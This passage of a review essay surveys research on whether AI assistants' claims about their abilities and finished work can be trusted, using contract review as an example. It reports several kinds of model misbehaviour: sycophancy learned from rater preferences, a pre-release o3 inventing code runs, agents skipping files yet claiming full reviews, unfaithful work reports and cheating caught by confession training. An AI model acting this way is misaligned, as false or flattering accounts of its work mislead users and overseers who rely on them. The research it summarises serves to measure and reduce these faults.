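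The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy whichever strategies earned higher payoffs. Trusting players were the most common type as long as each check reduced the checker's payoff by no more than about 0.3. When the reduction was much larger, players who always defect took over. Long dealings favoured trust across a wide range of stakes, but in dealings of about twenty rounds with very high stakes, trusting players almost disappeared and exploiters dominated.

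Whether exploitation earns more than cooperation depends on how long the dealings last and how often the user checks. An exploiter facing a user who checks one round in four gets away with about four defections. Leaving aside its own checking costs, it earns about 11 over twenty rounds, compared with 20 for cooperating throughout. If the user checks only one round in twenty, the exploiter gets away with almost twelve defections and earns 26, more than it would by cooperating. Over fifty rounds, however, it would earn 39 by exploiting that user and 50 by cooperating. A user can therefore check rarely without encouraging exploitation only if the other side expects a long relationship. The simulations also supported a middle rate of checking. When checking costs were low and trusting players checked very rarely, there was less cooperation than in a population with no trusting players or exploiters.

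Han and colleagues assume that every check reveals the truth, but a check that reliable would require the firm owner to pay a good lawyer. On the other hand, they give exploiters an unrealistic advantage by assuming they know exactly when a user relaxes. Their analysis covers deliberate defection, but a user who has stopped checking is equally exposed when the provider replaces a good AI system with a worse one without saying so.

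### Speakers who want to seem expert

A speaker who wants a reputation for knowledge may avoid answers that sound wrong, even correct ones. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) examines this incentive when two speakers compete. One is an expert who knows the answer, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. Both simply want a judge to pick them, and the judge has some rough knowledge of her own.

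Suppose the firm owner asks two assistants how many months' notice her contract requires, and only one of them can open the file. Notice periods run from 0 to 24 months, all equally likely, and her memory may be off by up to six months. If she tossed a coin to choose between the assistants whenever both answers fitted her memory, the one without the file would do best to say twelve months every time, because an answer in the middle of the range fits most often.

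In the equilibrium that is best for her, the informed assistant tells the truth and the other guesses evenly across the whole range. About 58% of the time, only one answer fits her memory, so she knows which assistant to believe. When both fit, each is equally likely to be right, so she can favour the more unusual answer without being wrong more often. Doing so removes the advantage of safe guesses. Under one version of her rule, she chooses an answer at the very end of the range in 83% of these ties. Overall, she picks the informed assistant 79% of the time. That would fall to 67% if her memory could be off by a year, and rise to about 89% if it were accurate to within three months. No other way of questioning the two assistants would identify the informed one more often.

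Prior reputation changes how the uninformed assistant guesses. Suppose the owner thinks one assistant is three times as likely as the other to have the file. If that assistant is the uninformed one, it guesses only between 8 and 16 months, because its reputation lets it win with unremarkable answers, which rarely reveal that it lacks the file.

The paper applies the model to a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare two answers and the developer rewards the system whose answer they choose. In the model, such comparisons can sustain truthful answers from a system with access to the facts, while systems without that access invent answers. When correct answers cluster around the middle, or one system starts with a better reputation, the invented answers shift towards what the evaluator already expects. This gives an economic account of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to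 tell people what they want to hear.

The encouraging result requires evaluators to favour the less expected answer when they can't decide, but Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence that people give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which both speakers talk nonsense and the judge picks at random. Hörner and Onuchic show that truthful reporting survives when both speakers are imperfectly informed and one knows less than the other. But in their model the speakers always know which of them is better informed, and a chatbot may be wrong about that.

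### Laboratory markets for services that buyers cannot judge

People can inspect clothes before they buy them, and they can judge a wine by drinking it. With credence goods, such as medical treatment or car repairs, buyers often cannot judge the quality even afterwards. For example, a patient who recovers after an expensive treatment does not know whether a cheaper one would have worked. Dulleck and colleagues use this distinction, and contract reading is a credence good.

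In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran a market experiment with 936 participants to see what makes trade in credence goods work. Making sellers liable for providing a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem made a crucial difference. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received, or letting sellers build a reputation, had little effect at best. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but did not make the market more efficient when sellers could get away with inadequate treatment. This is direct evidence that the prospect of future dealings may do little to improve trade when buyers cannot see enough of what they got.

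A later pair of experiments, reported in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024), shows which failures clients respond to. The first put 300 people recruited online into groups of three experts and three clients for 25 rounds. In each round, each client had a 40% chance of having a big problem and otherwise had a small one. Experts diagnosed the problem and chose either a cheap treatment, which solved only small problems, or an expensive one, which solved both kinds. One expert in each group diagnosed correctly 75% of the time and the other two 50% of the time. Clients could recognise individual experts from round to round but never saw how accurate they were.

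Clients who got the cheap treatment for a big problem saw that it had failed, which made them about 38 percentage points more likely to switch to another expert in the first ten rounds. Clients who paid for the expensive treatment when the cheap one would have worked saw only that their problem was gone, and this overtreatment had little or no effect on switching. After ten rounds, the more able experts had not attracted significantly more clients than the others.

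Contract review has a similar asymmetry. A dispute may expose a clause that the assistant missed, but if the assistant flags ten harmless clauses and the owner pays a lawyer to look at them, she may think it was being thorough. Reactions like hers would push providers towards excessive warnings without necessarily making the assistant better at reading contracts.

From round 11, experts could pay to raise their accuracy to 90%, and clients who chose them paid the extra fee. In some groups, experts could improve their own skill, and able and less able experts invested at similar rates. In other groups, experts could rent an algorithmic aid, which they could ignore. The less able experts rented it 73% of the time and the able ones 45%. According to the authors, some able experts refused the aid to show that they did not need it. Those who refused it and charged the same margin on both treatments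 attracted more clients.

At the prices in the experiment, clients lost nothing on average when an able expert who treated them honestly went without the aid, because its fee cancelled out the benefit. Clients of less able experts gained from the aid, so reputation helped to direct it to the experts who needed it. In the second experiment, some groups had only one round after the aid appeared, so experts had no future clients to impress, and the difference in use between able and less able experts disappeared.

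The prospect of future dealings can therefore make an expert's conduct informative when clients eventually see some of the results. A weak expert could copy an able one for a few rounds, but failed treatments would gradually expose the difference. However, all the experts were people. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that people in such markets are often more honest than pure self-interest would predict, and leaves open whether language models would be equally honest in the same role.

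### Whose reputation is at stake

The reputation condition works only if whoever decides what to claim also bears the loss when the claim proves false. A human lawyer usually does both. An AI assistant has a company name, a model name and a version, and a single failure may affect each differently. Gatta and colleagues draw a related distinction between an agent's protocol identity, its entry in a registry, and its economic identity, the person or company that can suffer consequences.

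The company has the clearest stake because it receives the fees and shapes what the assistant claims through training and standing instructions. Its size also makes false claims more likely to be exposed when it makes them to everybody. If each of 1,000 users has a 1% chance of noticing a failure, someone will almost certainly notice one. But one misread clause is little evidence that the assistant fails more often than it claims, so users would have to pool enough cases to show this before they could damage the company's reputation for reading contracts. Corporate reputation therefore deters flagrant false claims better than it deters inflated figures, such as a claimed success rate of 90% when the true rate is 75%.

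A version's own record has less time to matter. If there is a one-in-five chance each period that the company will replace the version, the weight on the next period falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and a good reputation that belongs only to that version is worth about 2.6 instead of 9. The company can also blame a failure on the old version and continue under the same brand, keeping much of its reputation. Gatta and colleagues found misconduct more tempting in that situation.

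The model probably has no stake of its own. It collects no fees and loses nothing when a user cancels a subscription. A prompt can tell it to act as if it had something to lose, as in the Confidence Game, but most users' prompts do not. Training gives it something closer to a stake, because developers reinforce the kinds of answer that evaluators choose. This is why Hörner and Onuchic can treat chatbots as if they wanted to be picked. After training, though, the firm owner's disappointment does not change the model she is using unless the provider uses her complaint in later training.

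A deployed model's claims thus depend more on what evaluators rewarded in the past than on what anyone stands to lose now. The evaluator's chance of noticing a failure also matters. Suppose a model gives confident readings of difficult clauses and half of them are wrong. An evaluator who spots one error in ten will mark down only 5% of these answers as wrong, and the model may learn to sound sure about the clauses it tends to misread.

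## Measurements of models: how well their statements about themselves match what they do

Unlike the firm owner, researchers can compare a model's claims with its results, because they choose tasks whose outcomes they can check. They have measured how accurately models predict their own success, report finished work and, less thoroughly, describe their own traits and inner states. Most of the tasks involve programming, where automatic tests can show whether an answer works, so the figures apply to contracts only by analogy.

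### Where a self-description comes from

When an assistant says it is good at reading contracts, it generates that sentence from its training and the text in front of it, not from a record of its past work. The training text includes many of people's descriptions of AI systems. Developers then train the model on how to talk about itself and on people's ratings of its answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may raise stated confidence if people prefer an assured tone. The company that runs the product can add standing instructions, for example that the assistant is an experienced contract lawyer. The current conversation matters too, since the user may have mentioned that the last review went well.

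None of this gives the model a record of how often it has read contracts correctly for other users. Unless someone supplies that record, the model has no more access to it than the owner does.

Instructions alone can change how sure a model sounds. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 answer multiple-choice science questions in different roles. The models stated higher confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman", although they got about as many questions right in both roles. These models are now old, but a provider can still write such a role into a model's standing instructions.

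### Forecasts before the work begins

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked GPT, Claude and Llama models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Separately, they had the models attempt the tasks. Every model forecast more successes than it achieved.

The forecasts still carried some information. The researchers measured discrimination with a figure called AUROC. If one picks a solved task and a failed task at random, AUROC is the probability that the model gave the solved one the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Most models did better than 0.5. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and seemed to discriminate better, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. (The researchers switched off hidden reasoning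 for this test, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its "forecast". Many people now use models with reasoning switched on.)

A second experiment gave the models a short track record to learn from. Each model could accept or decline nine programming jobs, offered one at a time. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, and the results of earlier jobs stayed visible in the conversation. Each job had a 50% chance of being one the model could do. On average, accepting every job would earn nothing, and accepting only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per job offered.

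Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, mostly by accepting fewer jobs and only slightly by getting better at telling feasible jobs from infeasible ones. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 jobs are feasible, and 32 of those are among the 50 that the model rates highest. If the model accepts all 100, it breaks even. If it accepts only the top 50, it wins $32 and loses $18, for a profit of $14, even though its ranking of the jobs hasn't changed.

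Even the models that learned remained overconfident. After seeing about half of their attempts fail, they still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%. Their decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts, so they lost money mainly because the forecasts were too optimistic. An everyday assistant is usually in a worse position because the conversation doesn't include a list of its past results.

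To test longer jobs, Barkan and colleagues used 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and asked the models to forecast their chance of success again after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models got to know each task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first step. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

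### A second look by the same model

Users often ask an assistant to check its own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 harder software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. After one agent wrote a repair, a second agent running on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could read the code but could not run the tests. In another version, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

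| Model | Repairs that worked | Average forecast, ordinary review | Average forecast, bug search | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | about 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | about 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | about 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The bug search lowered every model's forecasts by 13 to 15 percentage points, but they were still at least 20 points too high. On one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair, which later failed, an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the field the repair added, and gave it a 25% chance.

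Lower forecasts are not necessarily more informative. The bug search lowered GPT's confidence by almost the same amount on good and bad repairs, so it did not help tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues made GPT's ordinary forecasts much better calibrated by rescaling them to fit the known results. But rescaling does not help tell good repairs from bad ones either, and it requires past results, which the owner doesn't have. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failed repairs than on successful ones. That would make their forecasts more informative, but with only 22 and 27 successes, the difference could be due to chance.

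Seeing the finished work did not clearly help either. In all three models, forecasts that the reviewer made before any repair existed distinguished successful repairs from failed ones slightly better than those from the ordinary review afterwards, though the differences were again within the range of chance. The paper suggests that a plausible-looking repair may reassure the reviewer. A contract summary with clean headings and clause numbers might reassure a reader in the same way.

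The researchers also asked for estimates during the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, whereas Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet models became more confident. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, which may explain the conflict. The drop in Opus 4.5's forecasts was of little use as a warning, because it was about as large on tasks the model completed successfully as on tasks it failed.

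Asking models from several companies does not solve the problem. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models all tended to overestimate the chance of success, even though they had not copied one another. The bug-search prompt cut agreement to 44% of cases and raised the share of agreed predictions that were correct to 38%.

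### How the same figure can mean different things

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. Their confidence was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect.

The LifeEval test compares a model's stated confidence with the actual probability that its answer is right. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability, so researchers can make a question harder without changing its subject. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34% confidence on average, and the actual probability was about 10%.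 For the 20-year margin, they stated 81%, and the actual probability was 92%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

A user therefore cannot correct the figures by subtracting a fixed amount. Subtracting nine points would be far too little for the hard LifeEval questions and would make the figures for the easy ones less accurate. She would have to know how hard her question is for the model, and she can't tell that from reading a contract clause.

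On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six ordinary chat models. Barkan and colleagues found no such advantage for reasoning models in long software tasks. LifeEval may suit reasoning models unusually well, because each question contains the information needed to work out the odds, and some models may have been trained on the life tables.

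The meaning of a figure also depends on which model gives it. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a personal computer. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer, for example to configure a server. Before starting, the models overestimated their success rates by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points respectively on one benchmark, and by 15, 24 and 41 on a harder one.

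On one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. A user who saw only the forecasts would have had no reason to prefer one model over the other. The forecasts matched even though neither model was competing for customers.

Small models are also worse at recognising success. Suvarna and colleagues gave all three models the same 32 attempts at each task and had them pick the one most likely to have worked. On the easier benchmark, a random pick would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. The small models were right 54% and 55% of the time, and GLM-5.2 was right 65% of the time. So asking an assistant to try several times and choose its best answer helps, but it will still often pick a wrong answer when one of its attempts was correct.

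The newest proprietary models in these forecasting studies are GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer versions of all three have since come out. The evidence for improvement is mixed. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than the small models, and the Claude models in the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues improved with general ability, but ability made no consistent difference in the other families. Higher success rates also leave less room for overconfidence. A model that completes 95% of its tasks cannot overstate its success rate by more than five points, so its average forecast could look excellent even if it were just as confident on the tasks it fails. A more useful test would be whether its confidence drops on those tasks, but these studies provide no evidence on this for models they did not include.

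### Reports of finished work

When an agent reports on finished work, it usually has the evidence in its own log, so it doesn't have to guess as it would in a forecast. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, yet it repeatedly claimed to have run programs, in one case on a laptop outside the chat. When users questioned such claims, it often made up more details to defend them.

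Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve more recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. They asked each agent to review a folder of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report the scope of its review. Each folder was small enough for the model to process whole, and the prompts did not encourage lying. They then checked the logs to see which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it. They also planted defects in the files to see what the reviews would miss.

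| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 reviews | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in about two thirds of the reviews, and about 80% of those incomplete reviews were misleading. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, the table implies that only 47% of claims of full review would have been true. Agents that admitted gaps missed more defects than those that hid them, but their users knew that someone still had to check the unopened files.

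Models differed mainly in whether they misled through false claims or omission. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but another 54 didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews, though it never misled by omission. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete work than weaker ones. Telling agents to divide the work among helper agents led them to open more files, but at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

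These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly with Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The companies acknowledge the problem. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic measures false completion claims in its 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and that OpenAI, in its card for GPT-5.6, lists "overclaiming success" among the faults it found in coding work.

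Evidence from everyday use suggests a lower but still substantial rate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each claim with the agent's records and called it unfaithful if the records contradicted or did not support it. They found at least one such claim in 37% of the reports. Their published detection scores imply that about a fifth of the individual claims they could settle were unfaithful.

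Few of these claims seem to have been inventions like o3's laptop. The researchers also sorted 339 false or unsupported claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, while only 4% misreported whether or when an action took place or what it changed. In a typical case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Users may catch some kinds of false claim more easily than others, so the mix could be different among unchallenged claims.

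This kind of error is awkward for the firm owner because most of what the assistant tells her may be true. It may have marked twelve liability clauses in the main text, not looked at an annex, and then reported that it had marked them all. The twelve correct marks would make the report more convincing. The developers in the study could at least run the software and watch it fail, but sorting out a false claim still typically took three further messages, and one case in ten took nine or more.

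Admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents that had to build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine of their final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they fit the Confidence Game, where claims of low confidence were also more credible. If the assistant says it could not finish the contract, the owner can probably believe it.

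A second model can find many false claims if it has access to the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, each report along with the log of the work behind it. When they asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they had it check systematically for the kinds of error they had found earlier, those figures rose to 87% and 91%. However, many consumer products show the user only a summary of the log or none at all. Even a full log would not show whether the assistant had understood clause 14 correctly.

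### Traits and inner states

The owner might also ask whether her assistant is cautious. No test has an answer key for that, so researchers compare a model's description of its character with its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), language models filled in standard personality questionnaires and then did behavioural tasks. The training that turns a raw model into a chatbot made the questionnaire answers stable and coherent, much like a person's, but the answers did not reliably predict behaviour. Giving a model a persona moved its answers in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour. So if a provider instructs its assistant to be careful, the assistant may describe itself as careful but still read contracts the same way as before.

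Reports of inner states are harder to check, because a model can learn from its training text how people describe doubt. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a partial test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, added that pattern while the model was running, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Nothing in the conversation revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

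A follow-up, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), obtained the same 20% with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the question, for instance by offering a choice of concepts. The model was better at judging how strong the added pattern was, reaching up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on its internal state. But detecting a planted concept one time in five doesn't establish whether the owner's assistant misreads clauses more often when it says it feels unsure about them. The confidence measurements described earlier are more relevant to her because they compare a model's statements with its results, whether or not the model has any insight into itself.

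### Training models to report more accurately

Current models' habits are partly a product of how developers reward them. If a model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states, it has no reason to state an accurate figure. Developers can add a penalty known as the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the average penalty is:

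p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The average penalty is smallest when a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if its stated confidence is 70%, 0.25 if it is 90%, and 0.30 if it is 100%. Damani and colleagues added this penalty to a model's training in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and found that calibration improved substantially with no loss of accuracy.

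The method requires training questions with known answers, which are common in mathematics and programming but scarcer for commercial contracts. It also has to teach a model to judge its particular attempt, as well as which kinds of task are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies Brier-based training to small agents that do simulated household tasks. Before training, their early forecasts separated easier tasks from harder ones well (AUROC about 0.83). When the same agent attempted the same task several times, however, its early forecasts hardly distinguished successful attempts from failed ones (AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.61). An assistant with this weakness could tell the owner that a contract is difficult, but not whether it had misread that contract.

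Some improvement is possible without training. Xu and colleagues asked models to estimate how many of ten questions they could answer correctly, and collected the answers separately. On expert-level chemistry questions, this cut GPT-4o's average calibration error from 48.5 to 16.1 percentage points compared with asking for an answer and a confidence figure together. But it increased the error on some easy questions. Llama 3's error on college biology rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points because its estimates became too low. An estimate for ten questions also doesn't show which of them the model will get wrong.

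OpenAI traced o3's false claims about what it had done to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, but they were misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The training therefore does not seem to have carried over to long jobs that were possible but tedious. The rate might have been even higher without the training, but testing that would require a version of GPT-5.6 that had skipped it.

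In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 Thinking write a report after its main answer. This "confession" listed the instructions the model was supposed to follow and stated whether it had followed them. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the main answer. A model that had cheated on a task could therefore keep its reward and gain more by admitting it. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

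Confessions don't prevent misbehaviour, and a low rate in tests built to provoke it is weak evidence about subtler faults in ordinary work. Training models to confess also requires a grader that can tell an honest confession from a false one. In 2025, Anthropic reported encouraging results from a different approach, tested on models that generate statements they believe to be false. The best techniques it studied were further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty.

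All of this works best when the model has some internal sign that it skipped a file or broke an instruction. The OpenAI researchers found that when their model failed to confess, it was usually because it had not recognised its mistake. If the firm owner's assistant has misunderstood the termination clause, it may honestly report that it followed her instructions and read the contract correctly.

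## Experiments and interviews: what people infer before they have seen results

The firm owner knows her assistant's product name and sees how long its answer is, how sure it sounds and how quickly it arrived, but she never sees figures on its overconfidence. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues describe trust in AI as something people infer, and distinguish it from trustworthiness and from trusting behaviour. So a user can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or trust one in general and still refuse to act on a particular answer.

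Judging by such cues is reasonable when they occur more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Most of the experiments below change a cue while keeping accuracy the same, so they can show that people react to a cue that is uninformative in the experiment, but not that the cue is uninformative in other settings.

### Long explanations and expressions of doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compares a model's internal confidence in its answers, which users normally don't see, with readers' confidence in those answers. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured internal confidence as the probability the model gave the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own short answer was true and used the probability it gave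 to "true".

The main experiments had 301 participants in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The multiple-choice questions ranged from school to professional level and were too hard for most participants, who had to judge mainly by the explanation. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share that was right, and averaged the differences. They measured discrimination, or how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

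| Model | Calibration error, internal confidence | Calibration error, readers of usual explanations | Calibration error, readers of matched wording | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, readers of usual explanations | AUROC, readers of matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
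| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions. Readers' estimates of how likely the answers were to be right were much less accurate than the models' internal confidence, mainly because readers expected too many right answers. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and those who thought they knew a subject well were not significantly better at it.

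The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which may have exaggerated the overconfidence. GPT-4o mini, for example, was right on 85% of a large trivia sample but only 63% of the questions participants saw, so someone who expected its usual success rate would have looked overconfident. This selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both sets of questions.

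A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. Some were long, some were short, and some were a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences. Length could not have predicted accuracy here, because the researchers spread the lengths evenly over the same questions. Outside the experiment, length is still a weak signal, because models also write fluently when they are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences makes this worse, because people tend to prefer longer explanations.

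Readers had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". But in these experiments the model wrote whichever version the prompt requested. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When the researchers prompted it to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

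The researchers estimated the effect of honest wording by reanalyzing only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above that. The table shows that both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed for all three models. The researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the figures look better than they should, but for GPT-3.5 even the average result across all the cutoffs they tried was better than the result with the usual explanations. No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording than these participants had reason to.

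Matched wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An honest "I am not sure" would be more useful to the firm owner than to these participants, because the owner can take the doubtful clause to a lawyer.

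All three models are old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently, so the size of the gaps may have changed. But the effect of length is a finding about readers, and a newer model does not by itself make them less impressed by a long answer, although years of using chatbots might.

### Speed, apparent ease and the AI label

A fast answer can also look confident. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 506 people in total. In the first, participants watched an agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. They believed they were watching another person in some rounds and a robot in others, but both agents' choices and response times came from the same statistical model of a real person's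 performance.

Participants thought the agent was more confident when it chose faster, and speed affected their ratings of the robot about a quarter more strongly than their ratings of the person. They also gave higher ratings when the pattern was easier to see, but only if the agent had chosen correctly. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

Of these three cues, ease was a good guide to accuracy, because the agents were more often right when the pattern was clearer. The label was useless, since the two agents performed equally well. Speed may have carried some information in the first experiment, where each response time depended on how long the real person had taken over right or wrong choices of similar difficulty. Colombatto and Fleming do not report how well speed predicted accuracy.

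The label had a similar effect when the researchers replaced the pictured robot with a "computer algorithm", and a smaller one when the agents judged which of two countries had more people (63 for the algorithm and 59 for the person). There was no overall difference when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. These results suggested that people expect computers to be good at some tasks and assume that a good performer is confident. To test this, the researchers first showed participants two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%, and then made both equally accurate. Participants still rated the previously better one as slightly more confident (59 compared with 55), though this difference was smaller than the one made by the word "robot" and a picture in the first experiment.

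Most of these ratings measure only how confident an agent seemed, not how likely it was to be right. But in every experiment except the one with faces, participants also found the artificial agent more competent and trustworthy than the equally accurate person. In one experiment, participants received advice instead of rating confidence, and they changed their answers more often when the conflicting advice came from an algorithm. The preference for the machine weakened somewhat as participants watched it work, but did not disappear.

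Speed is harder to interpret with chatbots. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models take longer over harder problems, as people do. But a model wrote more when it got a problem wrong than when it got the same problem right, whereas people spent less time on their wrong attempts. A long wait may therefore be a weak sign that the answer is wrong. Less reasoning would not necessarily have produced a better answer, since the model may have written more because it was already having trouble with the problem.

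Users may instead take a slow answer as a sign of competence. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* describes research in which people judging complex reasoning problems strongly preferred someone who took time to deliberate, even when they had only a few seconds to choose. This need not contradict Colombatto and Fleming, whose participants mostly watched quick choices, where hesitation looks like doubt. A contract question is more like a complex reasoning problem, so an assistant that appears to think for two minutes may seem thorough to the owner when it is struggling. She also can't use speed to compare two products, because the wait depends on the provider's computers and the size of the model. A small model may answer sooner than a large one and be wrong more often.

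### A conversational style

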